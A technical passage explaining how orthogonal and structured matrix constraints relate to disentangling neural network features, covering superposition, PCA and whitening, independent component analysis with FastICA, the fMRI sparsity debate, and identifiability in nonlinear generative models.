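# Orthogonal and structured weight constraints for disentangling neural network features, and their links to independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders

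## Disentangled features, orthogonal matrices and why rotation matters

An artificial neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer, and computes its output from them. Each entry of a vector is the activation of one neuron, so a layer with 500 neurons represents each input as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Researchers would like to find separate properties of the input, such as the content and style of a picture or the grammar and meaning of a sentence, in separate coordinates, directions or subspaces of that space. This is called disentanglement. Ordinary training does not usually produce it, so some methods try to encourage it by constraining a matrix. The constraint may require the matrix to be a rotation, or to have columns that are nearly perpendicular, or entries that are non-negative or mostly zero. What such a constraint can achieve depends on some basic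 facts about rotation, which can be shown in two dimensions.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activation space. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three versions in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. Describing features as directions is more exact. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the activation vector is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, or h = Wf, where the columns of W are the directions.

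We often can't read off a network's features neuron by neuron, as we could if every feature's direction ran along a neuron's axis. In the vision model Inception v1, for example, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and two different arrangements of feature directions produce them.

A neuron can respond to several features simply because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start with two features, each aligned with its own neuron axis, and rotate the pair by 45°. The first feature then activates the neurons by (0.71, 0.71) and the second by (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back fully restores the original code.

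Trained networks do contain structure of this kind. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks used separable parts of the hidden state for two unrelated tasks. They deleted one part at a time and scored how selectively each deletion damaged the task assigned to that part. For networks with the smooth tanh activation, the score was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons, and only 0.08 after a search for a better assignment of neurons. The score was 0.37 when the parts were blocks of coordinates after a learned rotation.

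The other arrangement is superposition, in which a network represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and a readout of one picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse (rarely active). Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron as h = f₁ − f₂ and each is on with probability p. A decoder that uses the positive part of h for the first feature and the positive part of −h for the second is wrong only when both are on. At p = 0.05 it accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for at most 50% for any p.

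Elhage and colleagues observed the same tradeoff when they trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

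Such codes are readable only when they are sparse. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) place red, green and blue at 120° to one another in a plane. A dark red with intensities (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with intensities (1, 2/3, 2/3) then land on the same point. The two can be told apart only by assuming that at most two colours are present, which rules out the salmon.

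A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it can undo the first arrangement but not the second. Which of the two explains a given polysemantic neuron has to be tested, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from polysemanticity alone. Single neurons can still be a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B nearly reproduced its behaviour on subject-verb agreement. That is as compact as an account built from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large set. They attribute this to the neurons applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes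 a privileged basis.

### Orthogonal matrices, principal components and whitening

An orthogonal matrix Q is a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse, so QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Its columns have length one and are mutually perpendicular. Applying Q to two vectors a and b preserves their dot product, since (Qa)ᵀ(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb, so Q also preserves lengths and angles. In two dimensions, the orthogonal matrices are the rotations, with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), and the reflections.

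Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each have mean zero and variance 5, and their product averages 4. That average is their covariance. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives their correlation, 4/5 = 0.8. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the plotted data form a cloud stretched along the diagonal.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction of greatest variance, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the new coordinates are (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 9, and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, with variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. Whitening also gives every coordinate unit variance. In this example, it divides the two principal components by their standard deviations, 3 and 1, which makes the stretched cloud round.

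But whitened data stay white under any rotation. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that a matrix W whitens the data whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and that the solutions are W = QΣ^(−1/2) for every orthogonal Q. PCA whitening is one solution. Another, ZCA whitening, takes Q = I and keeps the new variables as close as possible to the old ones. In the example it yields (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and (2x₂ − x₁)/3, which also have unit variance and zero correlation. The data point (3, 3) becomes (1.41, 0) under PCA whitening and (1, 1) under ZCA whitening. One method therefore describes the point by a single active factor and the other by two equally active ones, and the covariances give no reason to prefer either. Kessy and colleagues find a criterion that singles out each common method, but their criteria concern compression and resemblance to the original variables, not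 whether a coordinate means anything.

### The rotation problem

Suppose that two uncorrelated hidden factors with unit variance, z₁ and z₂, produced the measurements through a mixing matrix A, so that x = Az. If A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), each measurement is mostly its own factor with some of the other mixed in. If A has rows (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), a strong factor raises both measurements together and a weak one pushes them apart. Both matrices give AAᵀ = Σ, because the second is the first multiplied by a 45° rotation. In general, (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ for every orthogonal Q, so no method that uses only variances and covariances can distinguish A from AQ.

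If the factors are standard Gaussian (independent, bell-curved, with unit variance), nothing else in the data helps either. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of z, and a rotation does not change lengths. As Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Qz therefore has the same distribution as z. AQz then has the same distribution as Az, so more data would not distinguish AQ from A. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also argue by counting that n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, while A has n² unknown entries. In the example, there are three covariances for four unknowns, which leaves the rotation angle undetermined.

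PCA does return definite axes, but Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) state in *σ-PCA* that these are the true axes only when the true transformation is orthogonal and the variances all differ. PCA would return the same axes for both accounts above. They would be right for the second but wrong for the first, because its columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are not perpendicular.

Narrowing down the factors further requires information or assumptions beyond the covariances. The classical assumption, which is the basis of independent component analysis, is that the factors are not Gaussian. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, prove that even Gaussian factors can be recovered under suitable assumptions about which factors influence which measurements.

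After whitening, an orthogonality constraint alone does not disentangle features. It narrows the candidates from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, which all satisfy it equally well, so another objective has to determine the rotation. Saha and colleagues obtained their rotation by training each block of rotated coordinates to be sufficient for its own task, and the separation they found is due as much to that objective as to the constraint.

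Networks have the same freedom. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the layers read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate this stream without changing the model's function, by absorbing the rotation into all the adjoining weight matrices. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, examines a smaller case, the product UVᵀ of two weight matrices. Replacing U and V with UQ and VQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the product and therefore the training loss unchanged. Plain gradient descent respects this symmetry, but the popular optimiser Adam breaks it by rescaling each coordinate separately. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by such rotations, and under Adam the matrix products that govern their attention ended up 56% apart. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026)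 notes that the residual stream acquires privileged axes in practice, an effect attributed to Adam. But there is no obvious reason why rescaling coordinates separately should favour meaningful axes.

### Four things that can be orthogonal

The literature applies the word "orthogonal" to several objects, and a result about one need not hold for another.

Replacing the activations h with Qh, where Q is orthogonal, loses no information, because Qᵀ reverses the change, and it preserves every length and dot product. A researcher can do this to a trained network without altering what it computes. However, overlapping features still overlap, and the number of coordinates stays the same. When Saha and colleagues allowed any invertible matrix within a bound on its distortion, the score for their tanh networks rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The score for their softplus networks fell from 0.73 to 0.70, so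 the extra freedom does not always help.

Constraining **a layer's weight matrix** to be orthogonal changes the network itself. The linear part of the layer can no longer stretch or shrink any vector, which helps keep signals and gradients from exploding or vanishing over many steps. *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio, 2019) traces the use of such matrices in recurrent networks to this problem. However, the layer loses the ability to amplify one direction and suppress another. Orthogonal weights also don't make a layer's outputs uncorrelated. For example, the identity matrix is orthogonal, and applying it to the two measurements above leaves their correlation at 0.8.

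**The atoms of a dictionary.** A dictionary is a set of n directions, called atoms, whose weighted sums rebuild activations. If the atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, each weight is the dot product of the activation with that atom. But then n cannot exceed the dimension d, and a full set of d atoms is just another rotation. A dictionary meant for superposition needs more atoms than dimensions, so it can aim only for low coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the Welch–Rankin bound, which states that the coherence is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three atoms in a plane and about 0.03, or an angle of about 88°, for 16,384 atoms in 1,024 dimensions. Even such small overlaps add up. By a related bound in Shi and colleagues' survey, the squared cosines between one of these 16,384 atoms and all the others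 must sum to at least 15 on average.

**The columns of a Jacobian.** A generative model maps latent variables z to an output such as an image. Its Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives, and each column gives the direction in which the output moves when one latent variable changes slightly. If the columns are perpendicular, small changes to different latents move the output in perpendicular directions. This condition applies at each point and doesn't fix the columns' lengths, so the map may still stretch and bend space. It also behaves differently under rotation. In the linear example, the Jacobian is A, and only the second of the two candidate matrices has perpendicular columns, so the constraint selects the same axes as PCA. But this selection rests on the assumption that the columns are perpendicular, and it is wrong if the first candidate is the true one.

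### Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training

A gradient descent step changes the entries of an orthogonal matrix slightly, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. One remedy is to build Q from parameters that always give an orthogonal matrix. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio start from an antisymmetric matrix S, one with Sᵀ = −S, and take its exponential, exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + …. The transpose of exp(S) is exp(−S), which is also its inverse, so exp(S) is orthogonal whatever the entries of S are. The optimiser adjusts the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. When n = 2, the single such entry sets the angle of rotation. The exponential reaches every rotation but no reflection, which does not matter for disentangling because the sign of an axis is arbitrary.

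The Cayley transform, (I + S/2)(I − S/2)⁻¹, is a simpler formula, but it cannot produce a matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. In the plane, this excludes the 180° rotation, which the transform approaches only as the entries of S grow without limit. The inverse also takes a lot of computation for large language models, so *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) approximates it with the first terms of a power series. *CWY Parametrization* (2020) reviews a third construction, which multiplies together Householder reflections. These are matrices of the form I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖², each of which flips space along one vector v.

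A looser remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. For columns of unit length, this is the sum of the squared cosines between them, counting each pair twice. The penalty is easy to add and applies to matrices of any shape, but it enforces orthogonality only approximately, and its coefficient has to be chosen. In experiments on convolutional networks, *An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) found penalty-type methods sensitive to that choice. With more columns than dimensions, the penalty cannot reach zero; for three unit vectors in a plane, its minimum is 1.5. The penalty also does not determine the rotation. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is orthogonal, turns WᵀW − I into Qᵀ(WᵀW − I)Q, whose squared entries have the same sum, so only the rest of the training objective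 can determine Q.

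## Independent component analysis: whitening followed by a rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined. It assumes that the hidden factors are statistically independent and rotates the whitened data to make the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between its outputs. Comon saw it as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only at the level of variances and covariances.

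### Sources and mixtures

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses this cocktail-party problem to introduce the model x = As, the same linear mixing as before, where s contains n unknown sources and x contains n recorded mixtures. The basic model has no noise or time delays. The task is to find an unmixing matrix W for which Wx returns the sources.

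Two variables are independent if their joint density is the product of their separate densities, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if a point (y₁, y₂) is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0), its coordinates are uncorrelated, but y₁ = 1 guarantees that y₂ = 0. The dependence is visible in higher powers, since y₁²y₂² is always 0, while independence would require it to average 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Rotating the axes by 45° moves the four points to (±0.71, ±0.71), and the coordinates become independent, like two coin flips. The covariances are the same before and after the rotation, so finding the independent axes requires higher powers.

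ICA cannot determine the scale or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, and so does reordering the sources along with their columns. By convention each source has unit variance, which fixes its scale but not its sign.

### An example with two uniform sources

The two measurements from the previous section had a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), which two different mixing matrices explained equally well. Suppose the true mixing matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each source is uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it unit variance. The points (s₁, s₂) then fill a square, and the measurements fill a parallelogram whose sides run along the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2). PCA whitening turns the parallelogram into a square with coordinates (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. This is the original square rotated by 45°, and ICA has to find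 the rotation that undoes this.

Excess kurtosis can do this. For a variable y with mean zero, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²,

where E denotes an average. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for spiky distributions with heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. Each uniform source has E[s⁴] = 9/5, so its excess kurtosis is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2.

For independent variables a and b, the average of (a + b)⁴ is E[a⁴] + 6E[a²]E[b²] + E[b⁴]. The term that kurtosis subtracts, 3(E[a²] + E[b²])², contains the same cross term, which cancels. Excess kurtosis therefore adds over independent variables, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴. A coordinate at angle t from the first true axis is s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t, so its excess kurtosis is

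−1.2(cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t).

The coordinate's excess kurtosis is −1.2 at 0°, −0.75 at 30°, −0.6 at 45°, and −1.2 again at 90°, where the coordinate equals the other source. Both PCA coordinates have an excess kurtosis of −0.6, and rotating them by 45° brings both to −1.2. If the other candidate matrix had produced the data, the PCA coordinates would already have been at −1.2, and the same rotation would have moved them away from the sources. Kurtosis can therefore distinguish the two candidate matrices. With Gaussian sources, excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

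The same reasoning works in n dimensions. A unit-variance combination z₁s₁ + … + zₙsₙ has excess kurtosis z₁⁴kurt(s₁) + … + zₙ⁴kurt(sₙ). The squares of the weights sum to one, so their fourth powers sum to less than one unless a single weight is ±1 and the rest are zero. If all the sources have the same distribution, mixing them brings the kurtosis closer to zero. This agrees with the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian.

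### Why only one source may be Gaussian

Kurtosis is one convenient criterion, but it can fail because a few non-Gaussian distributions also have zero excess kurtosis. Comon's identifiability theorem uses independence itself as the criterion. If the sources are mutually independent, none is constant, at most one is Gaussian, and A is invertible, then any invertible linear transformation of x with independent outputs recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale.

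For two sources with smooth densities, a short argument shows why. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*, builds a proof on the fact that the logarithm of an independent joint density has no mixed second derivatives. Let h₁ and h₂ be the logarithms of the two source densities. After whitening, the outputs y₁ and y₂ are a rotation of the sources by some angle t, so

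s₁ = y₁ cos t + y₂ sin t and s₂ = −y₁ sin t + y₂ cos t.

The log-density of the outputs is h₁(s₁) + h₂(s₂). Differentiating it once with respect to y₁ and once with respect to y₂ gives

sin t cos t [h₁″(s₁) − h₂″(s₂)].

If the outputs are independent, this must be zero everywhere. Either t is a multiple of 90°, and the outputs are the sources, possibly swapped or with their signs changed, or h₁″(s₁) = h₂″(s₂) for all s₁ and s₂. Since s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, the second case requires both derivatives to equal the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, which makes the density Gaussian. A wrong angle can therefore give independent outputs only if both sources are Gaussian. If only one is Gaussian, t must still be a multiple of 90°, because the other source's second derivative varies.

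Uniform densities are discontinuous at their edges, so they need a more general proof. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, set out the proof that Comon used. It relies mainly on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian or constant.

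The proof of that theorem uses characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of densities. If the weighted sums are independent, a sum of the logarithms of these functions must split into one part for each weighted sum, which is possible only if the logarithms are polynomials. Only constant and Gaussian variables have characteristic functions with polynomial logarithms.

To apply this to n sources, we use the orthogonal matrix that maps the sources to the whitened outputs. If this matrix does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, at least two of its columns have more than one non-zero entry. The corresponding sources each contribute to several outputs, so they would have to be Gaussian for the outputs to be independent. The argument uses only pairs of outputs, so pairwise independence is enough. When several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian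 ones, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with one another.

The theorem does not apply directly to a network in superposition, because an invertible A has only as many sources as measurements.

### FastICA

Hyvärinen and Oja's FastICA algorithm first centres the data by subtracting the mean. It then whitens the data with a matrix V, so that x̃ = Vx = (VA)s. Since x̃ and s both have identity covariance, (VA)(VA)ᵀ = I, and the new mixing matrix VA is therefore orthogonal. For 100 sources, this reduces the number of unknowns from 10,000 to 4,950.

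After whitening, the algorithm searches for an orthogonal matrix that makes the coordinates non-Gaussian. It can score each coordinate separately and still minimise the dependence between them. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. The mutual information between the outputs, a measure of their total dependence, equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. A rotation does not change the joint entropy, so minimising dependence means minimising the sum of the separate entropies. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so reducing the entropies moves the coordinates away from Gaussian. Negentropy is the difference between the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance and the entropy of the coordinate.

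Negentropy is hard to estimate from samples, and kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. In a set of 1,000 values with unit variance, a single value of 10 adds 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, which for a Gaussian is only 3 in total. FastICA usually replaces the fourth power with G(u) = log cosh u and scores a coordinate y by

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. Near zero, G behaves like u²/2, and far from zero it grows only as fast as |u|. The same outlier now adds about 0.009 to an average that would be 0.375 for a Gaussian. The choice is fairly free: Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can serve to build such a score.

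To find one component, the algorithm starts from a random unit vector w and repeats the update

w ← E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w,

dividing w by its length each time, until its direction stops changing. Here g is the derivative of G, which for log cosh is tanh. The formula is an approximate form of Newton's method, and it has no step size to tune.

The effect is easiest to see in the kurtosis version, g(u) = u³. If z₁, …, zₙ are the weights that the current coordinate gives to the true sources, the update replaces each zᵢ with kurt(sᵢ)zᵢ³. Cubing increases the ratio of a large weight to a small one. In the example with two uniform sources, a start 30° from a true axis moves to 10.9° after one update, 0.4° after two and 0.00002° after three. A start at exactly 45° would stay there because both weights shrink equally. The PCA axes are at exactly 45° in this example, which is a good reason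 to start at random.

To find all n components, FastICA runs the update on n vectors and must stop them from converging to the same source. It can find the components one at a time, subtracting from each new vector its projections onto the earlier ones. Alternatively, it can update all the rows of a matrix W together and then replace W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, which makes W orthogonal without favouring any row. Hyvärinen and Oja report that convergence is cubic, or at least quadratic, when the data follow the ICA model. Real data are harder to handle, and *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists noise, local optima and computational demands among the difficulties of traditional ICA algorithms.

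### The directions are perpendicular only in whitened space

ICA uses an orthogonal matrix but does not assume that the features are orthogonal, because the constraint applies to the rotation of the whitened data. Undoing the whitening to return to the original space stretches some directions more than others, which changes the angles between them. In the example, ICA recovers the mixing directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are only 37° apart and which PCA could not find.

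Whitening followed by a rotation assumes that the sources are uncorrelated. Every rotation of whitened data has uncorrelated coordinates, so if two true factors have a correlation of 0.3 in the data, no rotation can recover both exactly.

Each component also has two directions in the original space. The dot product of x with (2, −1)/3 gives s₁, while moving x along (2, 1) increases s₁ and keeps s₂ fixed. The first direction is perpendicular to (1, 2), the mixing direction of s₂, so s₂ does not affect the dot product. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which applies FastICA to language models, calls the two sets of directions the reading map and the writing map. Each component's two directions are parallel only if the columns of A are perpendicular.

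### Brain recordings and natural images

Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test by Vigário and colleagues (1998) in which the researchers deliberately introduced some of the sources. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields around a person's head on 122 channels while the person blinked, moved their eyes sideways and clenched their teeth for up to 20 seconds, with a digital watch one metre from the helmet. After whitening and dimension reduction, FastICA found separate components for the eye movements, the blinks, the heartbeat and the watch, and two for the clenching, apparently from different sets of muscles. The watch component appeared only after the researchers had filtered out slow changes in the signals. Independence was a reasonable assumption because these sources are physically separate processes.

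The ICA model may not hold for other data, but the algorithm will still return directions. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the model is false, ICA amounts to projection pursuit, an older technique that searches for non-Gaussian projections of the data. A clearly non-Gaussian component is therefore not evidence that independent sources exist.

The best-known early result on features came from natural images. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) treated small patches of photographs as vectors of pixel brightnesses and looked for independent components. Each row of the unmixing matrix is a filter that can be displayed as a small picture, and most of the filters responded to edges at a particular place and orientation, although nothing in the algorithm specified edges. This suggested that a purely statistical criterion could recover units that people recognise as meaningful. Olshausen and Field had obtained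 a similar result a year earlier by looking for sparse codes.

The coefficients of such filters are mostly near zero and occasionally large, which gives them a high positive kurtosis. Hyvärinen used this to remove noise from images, in a method called sparse code shrinkage. The method first replaces the ICA unmixing matrix with the nearest suitable orthogonal matrix. This only approximates the ICA solution, but uniform Gaussian noise keeps the same form under a rotation, so it still affects every coefficient equally. The method then sets small coefficients to zero, since they are probably noise, shrinks the large ones slightly and rotates back. In a demonstration with noise at half the level of the signal, it blurred edges less than the Wiener filter did.

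### Does ICA find independence or sparsity?

The image coefficients were both sparse and roughly independent, so the results fit either description. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that sparsity, rather than independence, explained ICA's success on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. fMRI tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers model a recording as a sum of spatial maps, each rising and falling with its own time course, and ICA usually treats the maps as sources and the voxels as samples. Daubechies and colleagues saw no physical reason why maps of different brain activities should be independent, yet the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, worked well on them. Infomax, which Bell and Sejnowski introduced in 1995,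 maximises the entropy of a network's nonlinear outputs.

To separate the two explanations, they simulated pairs of 100-by-100-pixel maps. Each map had a rectangular active box, with values averaging 2, on a background averaging −1, and the positions of the boxes determined how dependent the maps were. In one case, the boxes covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped on 3% of it, exactly the share expected by chance, so the maps were independent. Both algorithms failed to unmix them. When the researchers moved one box so that the two no longer overlapped, the maps became dependent, and both algorithms succeeded. With boxes covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. A more flexible algorithm, which also learned the shape of the source distributions, did better on the independent maps than on the disjoint ones.

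In an experiment that followed the same plan, three people watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each spanning 120° of a disk. Overlapping the wedges by 40° made them independent within the disk, because the overlap was a third of each wedge and each wedge was a third of the disk. The algorithms did at best slightly better with this arrangement than with the others. They usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the area analyzed.

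A published reply, *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013), traced the failures to the simulated distributions. An ICA source is the entire map, including its background. In the medium and large boxes, the mixture of active and background values had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. FastICA with a kurtosis score therefore has almost no signal for separating these sources, and standard Infomax assumes a single peak with heavy tails.

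Calhoun and colleagues generated new sources with these distributions, made them independent in every case, and mixed them with random matrices. They added a version of Infomax for flat distributions and a flexible algorithm called ICA-EBM. The table gives the average separation error, which runs from 0 to 1, and values below 0.1 count as good.

| Active box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy-tailed | Infomax, flat | ICA-EBM |
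|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA and the standard Infomax did best with the very large boxes, where activity was least sparse. The flexible algorithm succeeded in every case. These results explain the failure on independent maps better than a preference for sparsity does.

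However, the very large boxes are a weaker counterexample than they appear. When nearly every pixel is active, the map is sparse relative to the active level, because only the few background pixels differ from it. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. Kurtosis avoids this dependence because it is computed from deviations from the mean, and it is high when a few values lie far from the mean in either direction.

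The two groups also disagreed about an example often used to promote ICA, a cloud of points stretched along two slanted directions. Daubechies and colleagues had built the cloud from Gaussian pieces. Because ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, they took the algorithms' success as a sign that the algorithms respond to sparsity. Calhoun and colleagues pointed out that each source switched at random between a wide Gaussian and a narrow one, which makes its distribution far from Gaussian. They measured an excess kurtosis above 3 for both sources.

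The reply is convincing about the simulations, but it did not repeat the checkerboard experiment. Because all its sources were independent, it also left open why the algorithms can separate dependent ones. Part of the explanation is that the disjoint boxes were only slightly dependent. Their correlation works out at about −0.07, so requiring uncorrelated outputs did little harm. The rest is that neither algorithm measures joint independence directly. Each scores the shape of one coordinate at a time, and the standard forms of both suit heavy-tailed sources.

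Daubechies and colleagues show that if the sources are independent with density proportional to exp(−α|u|) and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable sources minimise the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which is also a standard objective for finding sparse codes. ICA and sparse coding therefore give much the same answer for independent heavy-tailed sources. They differ for uniform sources, which are not sparse but which ICA can still recover. They also differ for sparse features that tend to occur together, such as the features for a country and its capital in a language model. ICA may find such features approximately, but Comon's theorem does not guarantee it.

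## Orthogonal effects in nonlinear generative models

Comon's theorem requires a linear mixture, but an image is not a weighted sum of an object's position, size and colour. A model of images therefore needs a more general form, x = f(s), where the generator f is a smooth, invertible function. The task is again to recover independent sources s from x alone. At best we can recover each source up to a nonlinear rescaling, because rescaling one source leaves it independent of the others. If f can be any smooth, invertible function, independence is not enough to recover the sources even up to such rescalings.

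### Why independence is not enough

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone does not identify the factors behind nonlinearly mixed data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes their constructions in detail. One of them, the Darmois construction, transforms the measurements one at a time. If the measurements are people's heights and weights, it replaces each height with its percentile among all people, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The weight percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so the two new variables are independent. Starting with weight would give a different pair that is also independent. Neither pair necessarily resembles the factors that produced the data, and the construction gives independent variables even if those factors were dependent.

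A related construction mixes the true sources without changing their distribution. For example, given two independent sources that are uniform between 0 and 1, it converts each to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates the pair by 45°, and converts back. The rotation does not change the distribution of the Gaussian pair, so the new variables are also independent and uniform. But the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), and changing the first source alone changes both new variables. A generator that first undoes this mixing and then applies f produces exactly the same data from the new variables as f does from the true sources.

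Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any independent latent variables with a density in two or more dimensions, infinitely many generative models produce the same data from latents that are entangled with the original ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that, in this construction, changing one original factor changes every factor in the alternative model. A representation that is disentangled for one model is therefore entangled for the other, and an unsupervised method cannot tell which model is the right one because both produce the same data. The theorem covers arbitrary generators, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it does not account for the structure that real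 generative processes may have.

### Perpendicular effects

Gresele and colleagues proposed one such structure in an approach they call independent mechanism analysis (IMA). It builds on a principle from causality research that the separate parts of a data-generating process do not inform or influence one another. At a cocktail party, for example, the speakers do not choose their positions to suit each other or the microphones. For a generator, they took this principle to mean that the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular at every point, so that different sources have perpendicular effects on the output.

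One justification for assuming that factors have orthogonal effects is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. This argument is most convincing when a few factors influence many measurements. It is weaker when there are as many factors as measurements, because the small overlaps between directions add up.

To measure departures from this condition, they define a contrast at each point,

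c = log‖J₁‖ + … + log‖Jₙ‖ − log|det J|,

where J₁, …, Jₙ are the columns of the Jacobian J. The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box that the columns span, and the product of their lengths gives the volume of a rectangular box with the same sides. The two are equal only if the columns are perpendicular, so c is zero in that case and positive otherwise. For the mixing matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), the lengths multiply to 5 and the determinant is 3, so c = log(5/3) = 0.51. Reordering the sources or rescaling each one, even nonlinearly, does not change c.

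Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive average contrast if the measurements are dependent. They also rule out the rotated Gaussian solutions when the true generator is conformal, meaning it preserves angles, and the rotation moves the axis of at least one non-Gaussian source to a direction that is not a coordinate axis. The contrast can therefore distinguish a true generator with zero contrast from these false solutions.

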